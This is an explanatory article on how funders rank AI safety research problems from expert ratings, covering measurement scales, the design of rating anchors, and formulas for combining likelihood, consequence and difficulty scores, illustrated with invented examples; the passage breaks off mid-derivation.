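# Ranking AI safety research from expert ratings under a limited budget

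## Why research funders ask experts for ratings

Expert rating is a way of setting priorities in which specialists score every problem on a list, usually on scales of one to five, and an analyst turns the scores into a ranking. Some funders of AI safety research use these rankings to decide what to fund. AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it ranges from testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon to protecting the model's own files from theft. A funder in this field has a fixed budget, far more problems than it can fund work on, and little data on most of them.

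The Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in its first round. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101 for full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed those in depth, and 60 projects won grants, roughly one for every thirteen applications. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), put the total funding at about £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

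AISI had applications to read, but a funder still deciding which problems to invite applications on has to compare the problems themselves, with much less evidence. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) say that one thing holding the field back is uncertainty about which research directions would reduce risk most per additional dollar. They argue that without guidance, money and attention may go to the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, crowding out less publicized work that would achieve more.

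### From a list to a funding line

The route from a list of problems to a set of funded projects has seven steps:

1. Choose the items, meaning the problems or research areas that experts will rate.
2. Choose the criteria, meaning the qualities on which they will rate each item. A typical set is likelihood (the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period), consequence (the size of the harm if it occurs) and remediation difficulty (how hard the problem is to fix).
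3. Collect the ratings.
4. Combine the criteria, so that each item has one number, its composite score.
5. Combine the experts, who will have disagreed.
6. Rank the items by the result.
7. Draw the funding line at the point where the money runs out.

The order of steps 4 and 5 can vary, and the two orders need not give the same answer.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, documented most of this sequence in unusual detail. The authors, many of them from the security company Irregular and the research organization RAND, wanted a priority list for AI security, which overlaps with AI safety. Five scoping interviews gave them a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, proposed further projects and rated each one for importance, after the researchers had merged the duplicates.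 Seven other experts rated the effort that each project would take. Two researchers searched public sources and counted the efforts already under way on each. The scored list came to 68 projects, and the authors combined the three numbers as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for a possible new project. The value is divided equally among the existing efforts and the new one because there was no information on how much each existing effort contributes. The ratings for each criterion also had to be combined across experts before the criteria could be combined with each other, because one group had rated importance and another had rated effort.

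The choice of formula strongly affects the ranking. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first on importance, with 46.89, but scored only 0.18 on cost-effectiveness. A public hub for security guidance came first on cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, although its importance of 8.75 is the lowest among the twenty projects with published full scores. Across those twenty, importance varies by a factor of about five and cost-effectiveness by a factor of about a hundred. Effort and existing work, which make up the formula's denominator, therefore determine most of the cost-effectiveness ranking. Irregular noted in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

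Gekker and colleagues took roughly the top ten areas on each measure, merged some similar ones, and published eighteen priority areas without setting a budget or a funding cutoff. They disclosed that several of their recommendations match services that Irregular sells, and RAND gave its independent reviewers that disclosure before they read the paper. A funder using the list would still have to decide which of the two rankings to follow, and that choice depends on what the ranking is for.

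### Harm averted per dollar

For a funder who wants to prevent as much harm as possible with a fixed sum, the ideal ranking would put first the item on which a dollar averts the most harm. In symbols:

V = p · c · s / k

Here *p* is the likelihood of the harm, *c* is its consequence, *s* is the share of the harm that the research would prevent, and *k* is the cost of the research. The expected harm is *p · c*. Multiplying it by *s* gives the part that the research would prevent, and dividing by *k* gives the amount prevented per dollar. If the funder measures consequence in lives, V is in lives per dollar.

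Two invented problems show how the parts interact. Problem A has a 2% chance of occurring within ten years and would cause $50 billion of damage. A $10 million research program would remove 1% of that damage. Problem B has a 30% chance of occurring over the same period and would cause $2 billion of damage. A $5 million program would remove 5% of it.

| | Expected harm (*p · c*) | Harm averted (*p · c · s*) | Cost (*k*) | V |
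|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Problem B | $600 million | $30 million | $5 million | 6 |

Problem B is the better use of the money by a factor of six, even though problem A is the larger threat. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, for the recommendation to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend on them in proportion to expected harm. A funder who followed this advice would give more to problem A. Expected harm is a sensible way to decide which risks to worry about, but it leaves out whether research can do anything about them and how much that research would cost.

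The share *s* in the formula holds only for a particular sum *k*, because the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem may well achieve more than the tenth. The formula also treats each item as separate, although one piece of research can reduce several harms. A more basic problem is that a funder cannot look up any of the four numbers except, perhaps, the cost.

### Why ratings, and why from experts

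Many of the harms on a typical list have never occurred, or have occurred only on a small scale, so past cases can't show how often to expect them. The technology also changes so quickly that last year's incidents may not predict next year's. Saeri and colleagues give much the same reasons for using a structured survey of experts.

A funder could instead commission a detailed model of each problem, with estimates of every quantity in V. This may be worthwhile for one or two problems, but for a hundred it would use up time and money that could have gone into research, and many of the inputs would still be somebody's judgment. Ratings are cheaper and quicker. In the study by Gekker and colleagues, each effort-rating session lasted about an hour and covered 68 projects, which leaves less than a minute for each. That speed helps anyone who has to get through a long list, but it also limits how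 much thought goes into each rating.

Experts can also rate items that have no common unit of measurement. The same list contained a diplomatic strategy, a tamper-proof hardware module and a standard vocabulary for the field. It is hard to think of a measurement that would apply to all three, but an expert can rate each as more or less important.

Instead of ranking research topics, experts can list worthwhile ones and leave the choice to the reader. The best-known recent example in AI safety is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (8 May 2025), which aimed to set down points of broad agreement. A planning committee of eight scientists, including Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent research agendas. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April,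 where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it, and revised it over several rounds of comments.

The document covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research. It sorts the topics into three groups. Risk assessment covers estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying, designing and verifying systems that people can trust. Control covers monitoring and intervening once a system is in use, including work on making society more resilient. The document also identifies areas of mutual interest, such as verification methods and risk-management standards, where competing companies and countries could gain by sharing results, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information.

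The Singapore Consensus does not rank the research topics it lists. It includes both metrology (the science of making measurements precise and repeatable) and research on societal resilience, but it doesn't help a funder who can pay for only one of them to choose. This is probably partly why so many people from so many countries could agree on it, since scientists who disagree about which topic comes first can still accept that both belong on the list. O'Brien and colleagues count it among several good overviews of the field that don't rank topics, and they offer their own survey to fill that gap.

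Ranking by ratings is much older than its use in AI safety. In *Interpretation of subjective ratings*, Lloyd and Wilson (2002) describe subjective scores and rankings as familiar tools of hazard assessment and risk analysis in health and safety, but say the mathematics behind them is less familiar, so people may misapply the methods or misread the results. The practice of adding ratings for likelihood, consequence and difficulty into one score comes from risk management, where it is common. No published AI safety study appears to add exactly those three. Apart from the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, the closest are the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which multiplies importance by tractability (how much progress a given amount of money would buy), the study by Saeri and colleagues, which asks for probabilities of harm, and a 2020 workshop on AI-enabled crime.

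### What kind of number a rating is

Whether a funder may add or multiply ratings depends on what the numbers mean, and the usual vocabulary for this comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether anyone can measure human sensation, and ended in disagreement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed a way out. It defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, with different rules producing different kinds of scale. The way to identify a scale's kind is to ask how far the numbers could be changed and still serve the same purpose.

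| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers tell | Recodings that leave the meaning intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Which player is which | Any exchange of numbers, as long as no two players share one |
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Who came before whom | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | How large a difference is | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another, as in converting to Fahrenheit |
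| Ratio | Length | How many times larger one thing is than another | Multiplying by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet |

Each type allows fewer recodings than the one above it but supports more arithmetic. For example, a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10, since zero is a convention on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Zero length means no length, so a two-meter plank is twice as long as a one-meter plank in any unit.

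All four quantities in V are on ratio scales, so multiplying and dividing them makes sense. A rating from one to five is ordinal unless somebody has shown otherwise. An expert who gives one problem a 4 for likelihood and another a 2 thinks the first is more likely, but may think it twice as likely or a thousand times as likely. The step from 1 to 2 also may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

The wording of Gekker and colleagues' scoring guide implied that the top of the importance scale was worth far more than the middle, so before averaging they replaced the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. This keeps the scores in the same order, so by Stevens's test it preserves the meaning of an ordinal scale, but it can change which project has the higher average. Suppose ten experts all give one project a 4, while seven give a second project a 3 and three give it a 5. On the original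 scale the first project has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.6. After the recoding the second does, with 30.7 against 10. The first project has the higher median, or middle rating, on both scales. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their recoding may amplify extreme ratings. An analyst who averages the original 1 to 5 scores has also chosen a spacing, usually without giving a reason for it.

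Stevens thought that, strictly, means should not be used with ordinal scales, but he conceded that the practice often "leads to fruitful results" and that outlawing it would serve no good purpose. He warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians have objected to his whole scheme for classifying scales. Almost fifty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply the scheme fail to deal with the criticisms made when it was new and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. A funder does not need to settle that dispute, because the two projects in the invented case above change places by arithmetic alone, whatever the scale is called.

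## What the likelihood, consequence and difficulty questions measure

An expert who gives a problem a 4 is choosing the description, or anchor, that the survey's designers attached to that number. The anchor may be a word such as "likely", a range such as 10% to 33%, or an outcome such as more than a million deaths. If two experts read the same anchor differently, their ratings will differ even when they agree about the problem. An analyst who sees only the numbers can't tell whether the experts disagree about the problem or just read the anchor differently.

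### Likelihood

The simplest likelihood scales use words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Many professionals prefer words because a number can suggest more precision than they have, but readers disagree widely about what the words mean. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 924 members of the public read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability the writers had meant. The average best estimate for "unlikely" was 29%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 percentage points. One standard deviation either side of the average runs from about 8% to 50%, so two fairly ordinary readers could differ by a factor of six. For "likely", the standard deviation was 13 points.

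Those participants were interpreting other people's reports, but experts on a panel also seem to disagree widely about what probability words mean. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reproduce a 1998 figure showing the numbers that members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they associated with "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, a factor of about 10,000, and the ranges for "likely" and "not likely" overlapped. Cancer regulators often deal with very small probabilities, which may explain some of the spread, but people who study AI catastrophes do too.

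The usual remedy is to give each word a numerical band, but its effect depends on where the band appears. Wintle and colleagues tested this with four groups of participants. When the band was in brackets next to the word, 82% of best estimates fell inside it, compared with 59% when participants saw only the word. A table of bands behind a link raised the figure only to 64%, mainly because fewer than half of that group opened it. A survey that defines its labels on the first page and then shows only the words will probably have the same problem.

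Organizations also define the same words differently. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% in US intelligence reports but 5% to 10% on the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scale. Experts used the EFSA scale in *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, a study of treatments for animal by-products. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very unlikely" means anything below 10% and "unlikely" means anything below 33%, so the two ranges overlap. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to adopt ranges that don't overlap and to print the range every time it uses one of the words.

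The borders between bands can also be unclear. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. One level of exposure covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation that arises six times a year belongs. Krisper says that moving such a borderline case from the strictest safety class to the one below halves the development effort.

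For catastrophic harms, the bottom of the scale matters most. EFSA's lowest band is 0% to 1%, so a harm with a 0.9% chance and one with a 0.001% chance get the same rating, although the first is 900 times as likely. If each would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 9,000 and 10. A scale for such problems needs several bands below 1%, or a blank where experts can write a number. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, experts should state a probability or a range directly if they can, and the bands are there to help those who can't.

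Numerical probabilities don't help much if the experts have different events in mind. An AI-enabled cyberattack is practically certain within five years if a little damage is enough to count, but not if the damage has to reach $100 billion. A likelihood question therefore has to state the size of the harm, the period, and the precautions to assume. Saeri and colleagues asked for the likelihood of each level of severity over five years, first assuming that organizations and governments add no new precautions against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. Their description of the second scenario was short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

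Consequence can also affect the likelihood rating. Wintle and colleagues note that people interpret a vague probability word partly according to how severe the outcome would be. If a severe outcome changes what an expert means by "likely", a score that combines likelihood with consequence counts some of the consequence twice.

### Consequence

A consequence scale for AI has to rate harms as different as deaths, stolen money and rigged elections on the same few levels. Saeri and colleagues adapted theirs from two existing sets of harm scales and tested it with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. It has five levels and covers ten areas of harm. Five are harm to people's bodies, infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

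| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
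| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in |

The top of each money band from level 2 to level 4 is a hundred times the bottom. Such wide bands suit a subject in which losses range from a few thousand dollars to trillions, but they make averages of the level numbers misleading. If an expert thinks a $10 million loss (level 3) and a $1 trillion loss (level 5) are equally likely, the average level is 4. Level 4 covers losses only up to $10 billion, but the average loss is about $500 billion.

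The published scale leaves a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion for both financial loss and property damage. The version put online by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues explain that "catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion. During testing they raised that threshold to $100 billion, partly because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the top of "severe" where it was. They acknowledge that a $50 billion loss therefore fits no level. An expert rating problem A from the earlier invented comparison, which would cause $50 billion of damage, would have to choose between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion.

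It is also doubtful that a given level means the same amount of harm in every area. Level 4 starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The implied dollar value per person is therefore ten times lower at level 5, which seems unintended. With the original level 5 threshold of $10 billion, it would have been $10,000 per death.

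Harm to democratic norms is even harder to compare, since there is no agreement on how many deaths would be as bad as losing a democracy. On this scale, an authoritarian takeover is at the same level as a $100 million loss, which a large company could survive. Saeri and colleagues also doubt the equivalence at the top of the scale, and suggest authoritarian lock-in may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think a proper fix would take a separate study to build agreement on the anchors. Such a study could show where experts agree, but how many lives a democracy is worth is largely a question of values, and expertise in AI doesn't give anyone special authority to answer it.

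This affects the ranking because, according to MIT FutureTech, experts who expected several kinds of harm were instructed to use the highest level that any of them reached. An item can therefore get a high rating through whichever area has the easiest anchor. Harm in additional areas doesn't raise the rating unless it reaches a higher level. A problem whose only harm is a $200 million loss is at level 4, and so is one that kills 500,000 people, costs $9 billion and brings down a government.

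The top level has no ceiling, so the deaths of two million people and the extinction of humanity both get a 5. A funder who cares mainly about extinction can't use the ratings to distinguish it from smaller catastrophes. Studies are also hard to compare when they use different thresholds. An earlier forecasting tournament set its threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, which Saeri and colleagues give as a reason its probabilities were much lower than theirs.

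None of the scale's ten areas covers harm to AI systems themselves, so experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights. They found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgment that it is unimportant. The scale may also fit gradual social change poorly, though less so, because its anchors are easier to picture for an attack than for a slow loss of jobs or trust.

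### Remediation difficulty

"How hard is this problem to fix?" can be a question about money, time or the chance of success, and each affects the value of research differently. Suppose a $10 million program would prevent $100 million of harm over the next ten years, so that V, the harm averted per dollar, is 10. Three kinds of difficulty could reduce it:

- **Cost.** The program needs $100 million instead of $10 million, and V falls to 1.
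- **Chance of success.** The program still costs $10 million but has only a 10% chance of working, and V again falls to 1.
- **Time.** The program works but takes eight years. If the harm is equally likely to arise in any year, only the last two years' worth is preventable, and V falls to 2.

An expert might reasonably rate the expensive program, the long shot and the slow program all 5 out of 5 for difficulty, even though they call for different decisions. A funder with $30 million can't pay for the expensive program, but could fund three long shots and hope that one works. The slow program may be worth starting immediately or not at all. Asking "What would it cost?" and "What is the chance that it works?" keeps information that a single difficulty rating loses.

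Experts can also disagree about whether a high difficulty rating should move a problem up the list or down it. In some fields it moves up. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to rank the ways a product could fail, and a failure gets a higher score, called the risk priority number, if it is harder to detect. The car standard, which Krisper also describes, rates hazards for severity, exposure and controllability. A hazard with the worst ratings for severity and exposure falls into class B if drivers can easily control it, and into class D, the strictest, if they can't. Experts at a 2019 workshop on AI-enabled crime also ranked threats partly by how difficult they would be to stop, according to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*. Fake audio and video came first in the results, published in 2020, and was described in the study as difficult to detect and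 stop.

A funder usually wants the opposite order, since a problem that is hard to solve returns less per dollar. Both orders are valid because they serve different purposes. A threat ranking should show which harms will get past existing defenses, and harms that nobody can detect are more likely to. A funding list should show where new research would prevent the most harm. A problem can be hard to stop today but easy to solve with research, perhaps because nobody has tried, and a funder would want to find such problems. They would get a high difficulty rating on the threat version of the question and a low one on the funding version.

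Even in a threat ranking, a separate rating that adds points for weak detection or control may count existing defenses twice if experts have already allowed for them when rating likelihood. Krisper objects that detecting a hazard does not make it less severe, and adds that many methods leave out control because an analyst can represent it as a lower probability or a smaller impact.

A panel that mixes the two readings can lose the information altogether. For example, ten experts might all agree that problem X is very hard to solve and problem Y very easy. They rate both on a scale labeled only "difficulty, 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest priority." Five think as threat analysts and give X a 5 and Y a 1. The other five think as funders and do the reverse, so both problems average 3. With seven threat analysts and three funders, X averages 3.8 and Y 2.2. The four-point difference shrinks to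 1.6, and a funder using the list would still wrongly rank X above Y. The averages would not reveal the mistake, but a chart of the individual ratings would show them bunched at the two ends of the scale.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how difficult each risk is to reduce. They list this among the study's limitations because a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce may call for a different response, such as restricting the use of the technology, than a moderate risk that is easy to fix.

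### Agreement scales and magnitude scales

In some surveys, experts rate how strongly they agree with a statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The rating shows how confident they are that the statement is true. If the statement is that an effect exceeds some threshold, the rating doesn't show by how much.

Suppose experts rate their agreement with the statement "Solving this problem would prevent at least $1 billion of damage." One expert is certain that solving problem C would prevent $2 billion of damage, so she strongly agrees, which scores 5. She thinks solving problem D has a 70% chance of preventing $50 billion of damage and a 30% chance of preventing nothing, so she agrees less strongly, which scores 4. Problem C ranks first, although the expected benefit of solving problem D is $35 billion, more than seventeen times that of solving problem C.

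Asking for the probability that something passes a threshold is useful to someone who needs a yes or a no, such as a regulator deciding whether a treatment meets a requirement. In the study of animal by-products, experts gave the probability that a treatment achieved a set reduction in microbes for each of 52 combinations. A funder choosing between problems that all pass the threshold needs to know by how much each one passes it.

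On a magnitude scale, experts rate size directly. Saeri and colleagues used one for vulnerability, from "not at all vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable", with a separate "don't know" option. On an agreement scale without that option, a middle rating could come from an expert who thinks the chances are even or from one who has no idea. But "extremely" is as open to interpretation as "unlikely", so it also needs a numerical anchor. Magnitude scales also don't measure confidence. An expert who is sure of a moderate effect and one who is torn between a tiny and an enormous effect may both choose the middle of the scale.

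### Splitting one problem into several items

The ratings also depend on how much each item covers. Saeri and colleagues put state-run autonomous weapons programs and lone attackers with off-the-shelf AI tools in one category. They used coarse categories because finer ones would have meant too many questions for the experts, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden important differences within categories. Whoever writes the list makes dozens of such choices, and those choices can change which projects get money.

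Suppose a funder will pay for the top three items, ranked by expected harm. The list can include cyberattacks as one item or as three:

| Rank | Cyberattacks as one item | Cyberattacks as three items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattacks, $3.0 billion | Fraud, $2.0 billion |
| 2 | Fraud, $2.0 billion | Attacks on power grids, $1.1 billion |
| 3 | Privacy loss, $0.8 billion | Attacks on banks, $1.0 billion |
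| 4 | | Attacks on hospitals, $0.9 billion |
| 5 | | Privacy loss, $0.8 billion |

The underlying risks are the same in both lists. Splitting the cyberattack category moves cyberattacks out of first place but gives them two of the three grants, and privacy loses its funding.

The effect can be stronger with ratings than with dollar estimates because each rating covers a wide range. Losses of $1 billion and $3 billion, for example, are both at level 4 on the severity scale. If a $3 billion problem is split into three smaller items, each may keep the original's consequence rating, and the one problem could then take up three places near the top of the list.

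Splitting a problem into several items can lower its ranking when experts pick favorites instead of rating every item. Saeri and colleagues also asked each expert to name three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of disinformation and influence with 22.1% and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6%. The last two are closely related. If the list had combined them and the same experts had chosen the combined item, its share would have been between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many picked both, and it could easily have come first.

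Ranking by harm averted per dollar removes much of this problem. If attacks on banks account for a third of the harm and a third of the research cost, V is the same for the part as for the whole. This works only if the research cost divides in the same proportions as the harm. One tool for finding software flaws might protect power grids, banks and hospitals. If these were three separate items, each would carry the tool's full cost, and all three would look like worse investments than the tool is.

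## Rules for combining the three ratings into one score

The analyst needs to combine the experts' three ratings of each item into one score. In the formulas below, L is the rating for likelihood, C for consequence, and F for ease of fixing. Experts rate difficulty from 1 to 5, and F is 6 minus that rating, so a high value of L, C or F is a reason to fund the item.

| Rule | Formula | A real use |
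|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | L + C + F | Safety classes for car electronics |
| Weighted sum | w₁L + w₂C + w₃F | Job-seeker ratings in Austria |
| Product | L × C × F | The risk priority number in engineering |
| Minimum | The lowest of L, C and F | A ranking of AI-enabled crimes, in a modified form |
| One criterion first | Sort by C, break ties by L, then by F | Olympic medal tables |

The rules can disagree about the same ratings, as three invented items show:

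| | L | C | F | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | **11** | 25 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | **32** | 2 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | **3** |

Item 1 has the highest sum, item 2 the highest product and item 3 the highest minimum, so the choice of formula would determine which item a funder supported if they could pay for only one.

### Sums

Car engineers who follow ISO 26262 add three ratings for each hazard. They rate exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) from 0 to 4, severity from 0 to 3, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means drivers can hardly avoid the harm. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a total of 10 puts the hazard in class D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 put it in classes C, B and A. Hazards with lower totals get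 no class, and these make up half of the 36 possible combinations of nonzero ratings.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of a hazard with medium exposure (3) that drivers can normally control (2) but that could kill someone (3). The ratings add up to 8, so the hazard is in class B.

Adding works here because of how the standard's scales are spaced. Electronic Design reports that each class of exposure or controllability differs from the next by an order of magnitude, which the standard's examples suggest means a factor of ten. If one situation is ten times rarer than another but drivers in it are ten times as likely to fail to avoid the harm, both have the same chance of ending in harm and get the same total.

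The order-of-magnitude statement applies only to exposure and controllability. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the quantity by roughly the same factor. But for severity, the factor depends on how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, and engineers can't measure that.

In a weighted sum, the analyst multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Krisper cites a scheme that Austria's public employment service introduced in 2018 to rate how likely people were to stay unemployed. The scheme combined gender, age, disability, education, career history and other factors, using weights from historical data. The weights reproduced existing bias, including lower job chances for women, which caused a public dispute.

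The Austrian service could estimate weights from its records of who had found work. A funder of AI safety research has no comparable record of AI catastrophes and the research that prevented them, so the weights need another source. The obvious candidate is the anchors on the rating scales.

### Products

The best-known score made by multiplying ratings is the risk priority number from failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability, and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (Sadia, Hosan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a failure rated 5, 3 and 6, which scores 90. It describes the number as a way to allocate limited resources, so a failure that scores 900 should get attention before one that scores 30.

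They also applied the method to an underground store for nuclear waste. Corrosion of the steel container got 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a product of 48. Unfavorable chemical conditions got 7, 3 and 3, for a product of 63. The chemical conditions ranked above corrosion, although they were rated less severe, because they would be harder to detect.

Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be the product of the three ratings. No three ratings multiply to anything between 900 and 1,000, for example, while many different combinations can give the same product. Sadia and colleagues point out that 24 combinations give a product of 120, including one with a severity of 2 and another with a severity of 8. An engineer who sees only the product can't tell a minor failure that happens often from a serious one that happens less often.

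### The minimum, and the workshop on AI-enabled crime

A minimum suits an analyst who thinks a problem matters only if it is bad in more than one way. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, used a version of it to rank crimes that AI might make possible over about the next 15 years. In February 2019 they held a two-day workshop with the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) for 31 people: 14 academics, 10 people from the public sector, including the police and defense, and 7 from companies.

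The participants worked in groups of four to six, each with a mixture of backgrounds. (The article gives the number of groups as six in the text and five in a caption.) The organizers supplied a list of possible crimes, which they had collected from research, news reports and fiction, and the groups could add their own. Each group then rated the crimes on four criteria:

- harm to victims or to society
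- profit to the criminal, including aims other than money, such as spreading terror
- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be
- difficulty of defeat, or how hard it would be to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable

The organizers told the groups to keep the criteria separate. For instance, participants rating harm had to assume that the crime succeeded, so that an unlikely crime would not lose points twice.

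The groups used a simplified form of Q-sorting, a method from psychology, instead of choosing numbers. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares, with a separate grid for each criterion. The grid's seven columns ran from least to most worrying and had room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. Only one crime fitted in the most worrying column, so no group could put everything there. Participants could move earlier notes as new crimes came up.

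Caldwell and colleagues scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, and averaged across the groups. They then rescaled each criterion so that all four had the same average and the same spread. This left 18 crimes, and each got a combined score:

score = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum represents the chance that the crime would succeed, and the second how bad it would be. Taking the lower of the two keeps a crime from ranking high if it is likely to succeed but trivial, or terrible but impossible to carry out. The researchers grouped the results into eight levels to avoid false precision.

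Fake audio and video used to impersonate people came first, with high ratings on all four criteria. The other five crimes in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to the victim, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. Forged art and music came last.

The rule takes the minimum of the two sums, so a high rating can still make up for a low one within each sum. For example, participants thought that barriers and traffic restrictions would stop driverless vehicles fairly easily, but the crime still reached the top group, partly because they thought it was highly achievable. For terrorism, harm and profit overlap because harm is the criminal's aim, so adding them counts some of the harm twice.

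Taking the minimum also ignores how far the other values exceed it. If two crimes both score 1.0 for harm plus profit, and their other sums are 1.1 and 3.0, both get a final score of 1.0, although the second is more likely to succeed and so has the higher expected harm. Caldwell and colleagues said it was unclear how to weight the four criteria, and that readers should take their approach as only broadly indicative.

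They also suggested a different approach to spending, which was to look for crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Autonomous attack drones are an example, since participants rated their potential harm as high but thought physical barriers would often be enough protection. In the combined ranking, where being easy to defeat lowers the score, drones were only in the middle group.

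### Sorting by one criterion first

A funder could rank by consequence first, use likelihood only to break ties, and use ease of fixing only to break any ties that remain. Newspapers often rank countries this way in Olympic medal tables, by gold medals and then by silver. This method avoids arithmetic on ordinal scales because it uses only the order of the ratings.

The drawback of sorting this way is that a one-level difference on the first criterion outweighs any difference on the other two. On scales of 1 to 5, it gives exactly the same order as the weighted sum 25C + 5L + F, because 5L + F can vary by at most 24 points. A catastrophic harm with a one-in-a-million chance would rank above a severe harm that is almost certain. Few funders would choose weights of 25, 5 and 1 if asked to set them explicitly.

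ISO 26262 contains a milder version, in which a hazard that scores zero on any criterion gets no class. Without this exception, a fault that injures nobody could still get 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, and its total of 7 would put it in class A. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes a new way to assess controllability in self-driving cars, keeps the exception for severity and calls it "severity dominance". A funder could screen a list the same way, for example by dropping every item with a negligible consequence, and then use a different rule for the rest.

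### When a sum gives the right order

The quantity that a funder wants to rank by is the harm averted per dollar, V = p · c · s / k. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the division into subtraction:

log V = log p + log c + log s − log k

Whenever V is larger, log V is larger too, so both give the same ranking. Problems A and B, the invented pair from the start, show this. In base 10, where each unit stands for a factor of ten, their logarithms are:

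| | log p | log c | log s | log k | log V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | −1.70 | 10.70 | −2.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| Problem B | −0.52 | 9.30 | −1.30 | 6.70 | 0.78 |

Problem B is ahead by 0.78, and 10 to the power of 0.78 is about 6, the same advantage as before.

A plain sum of ratings gives this order if the ratings behave like logarithms. Suppose that

L = a₁ + b · log p

C = a₂ + b · log c

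F = a₃ + b · log (s / k)

where *b* is positive and the same in all three lines. Then

L + C + F = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) + b · log V

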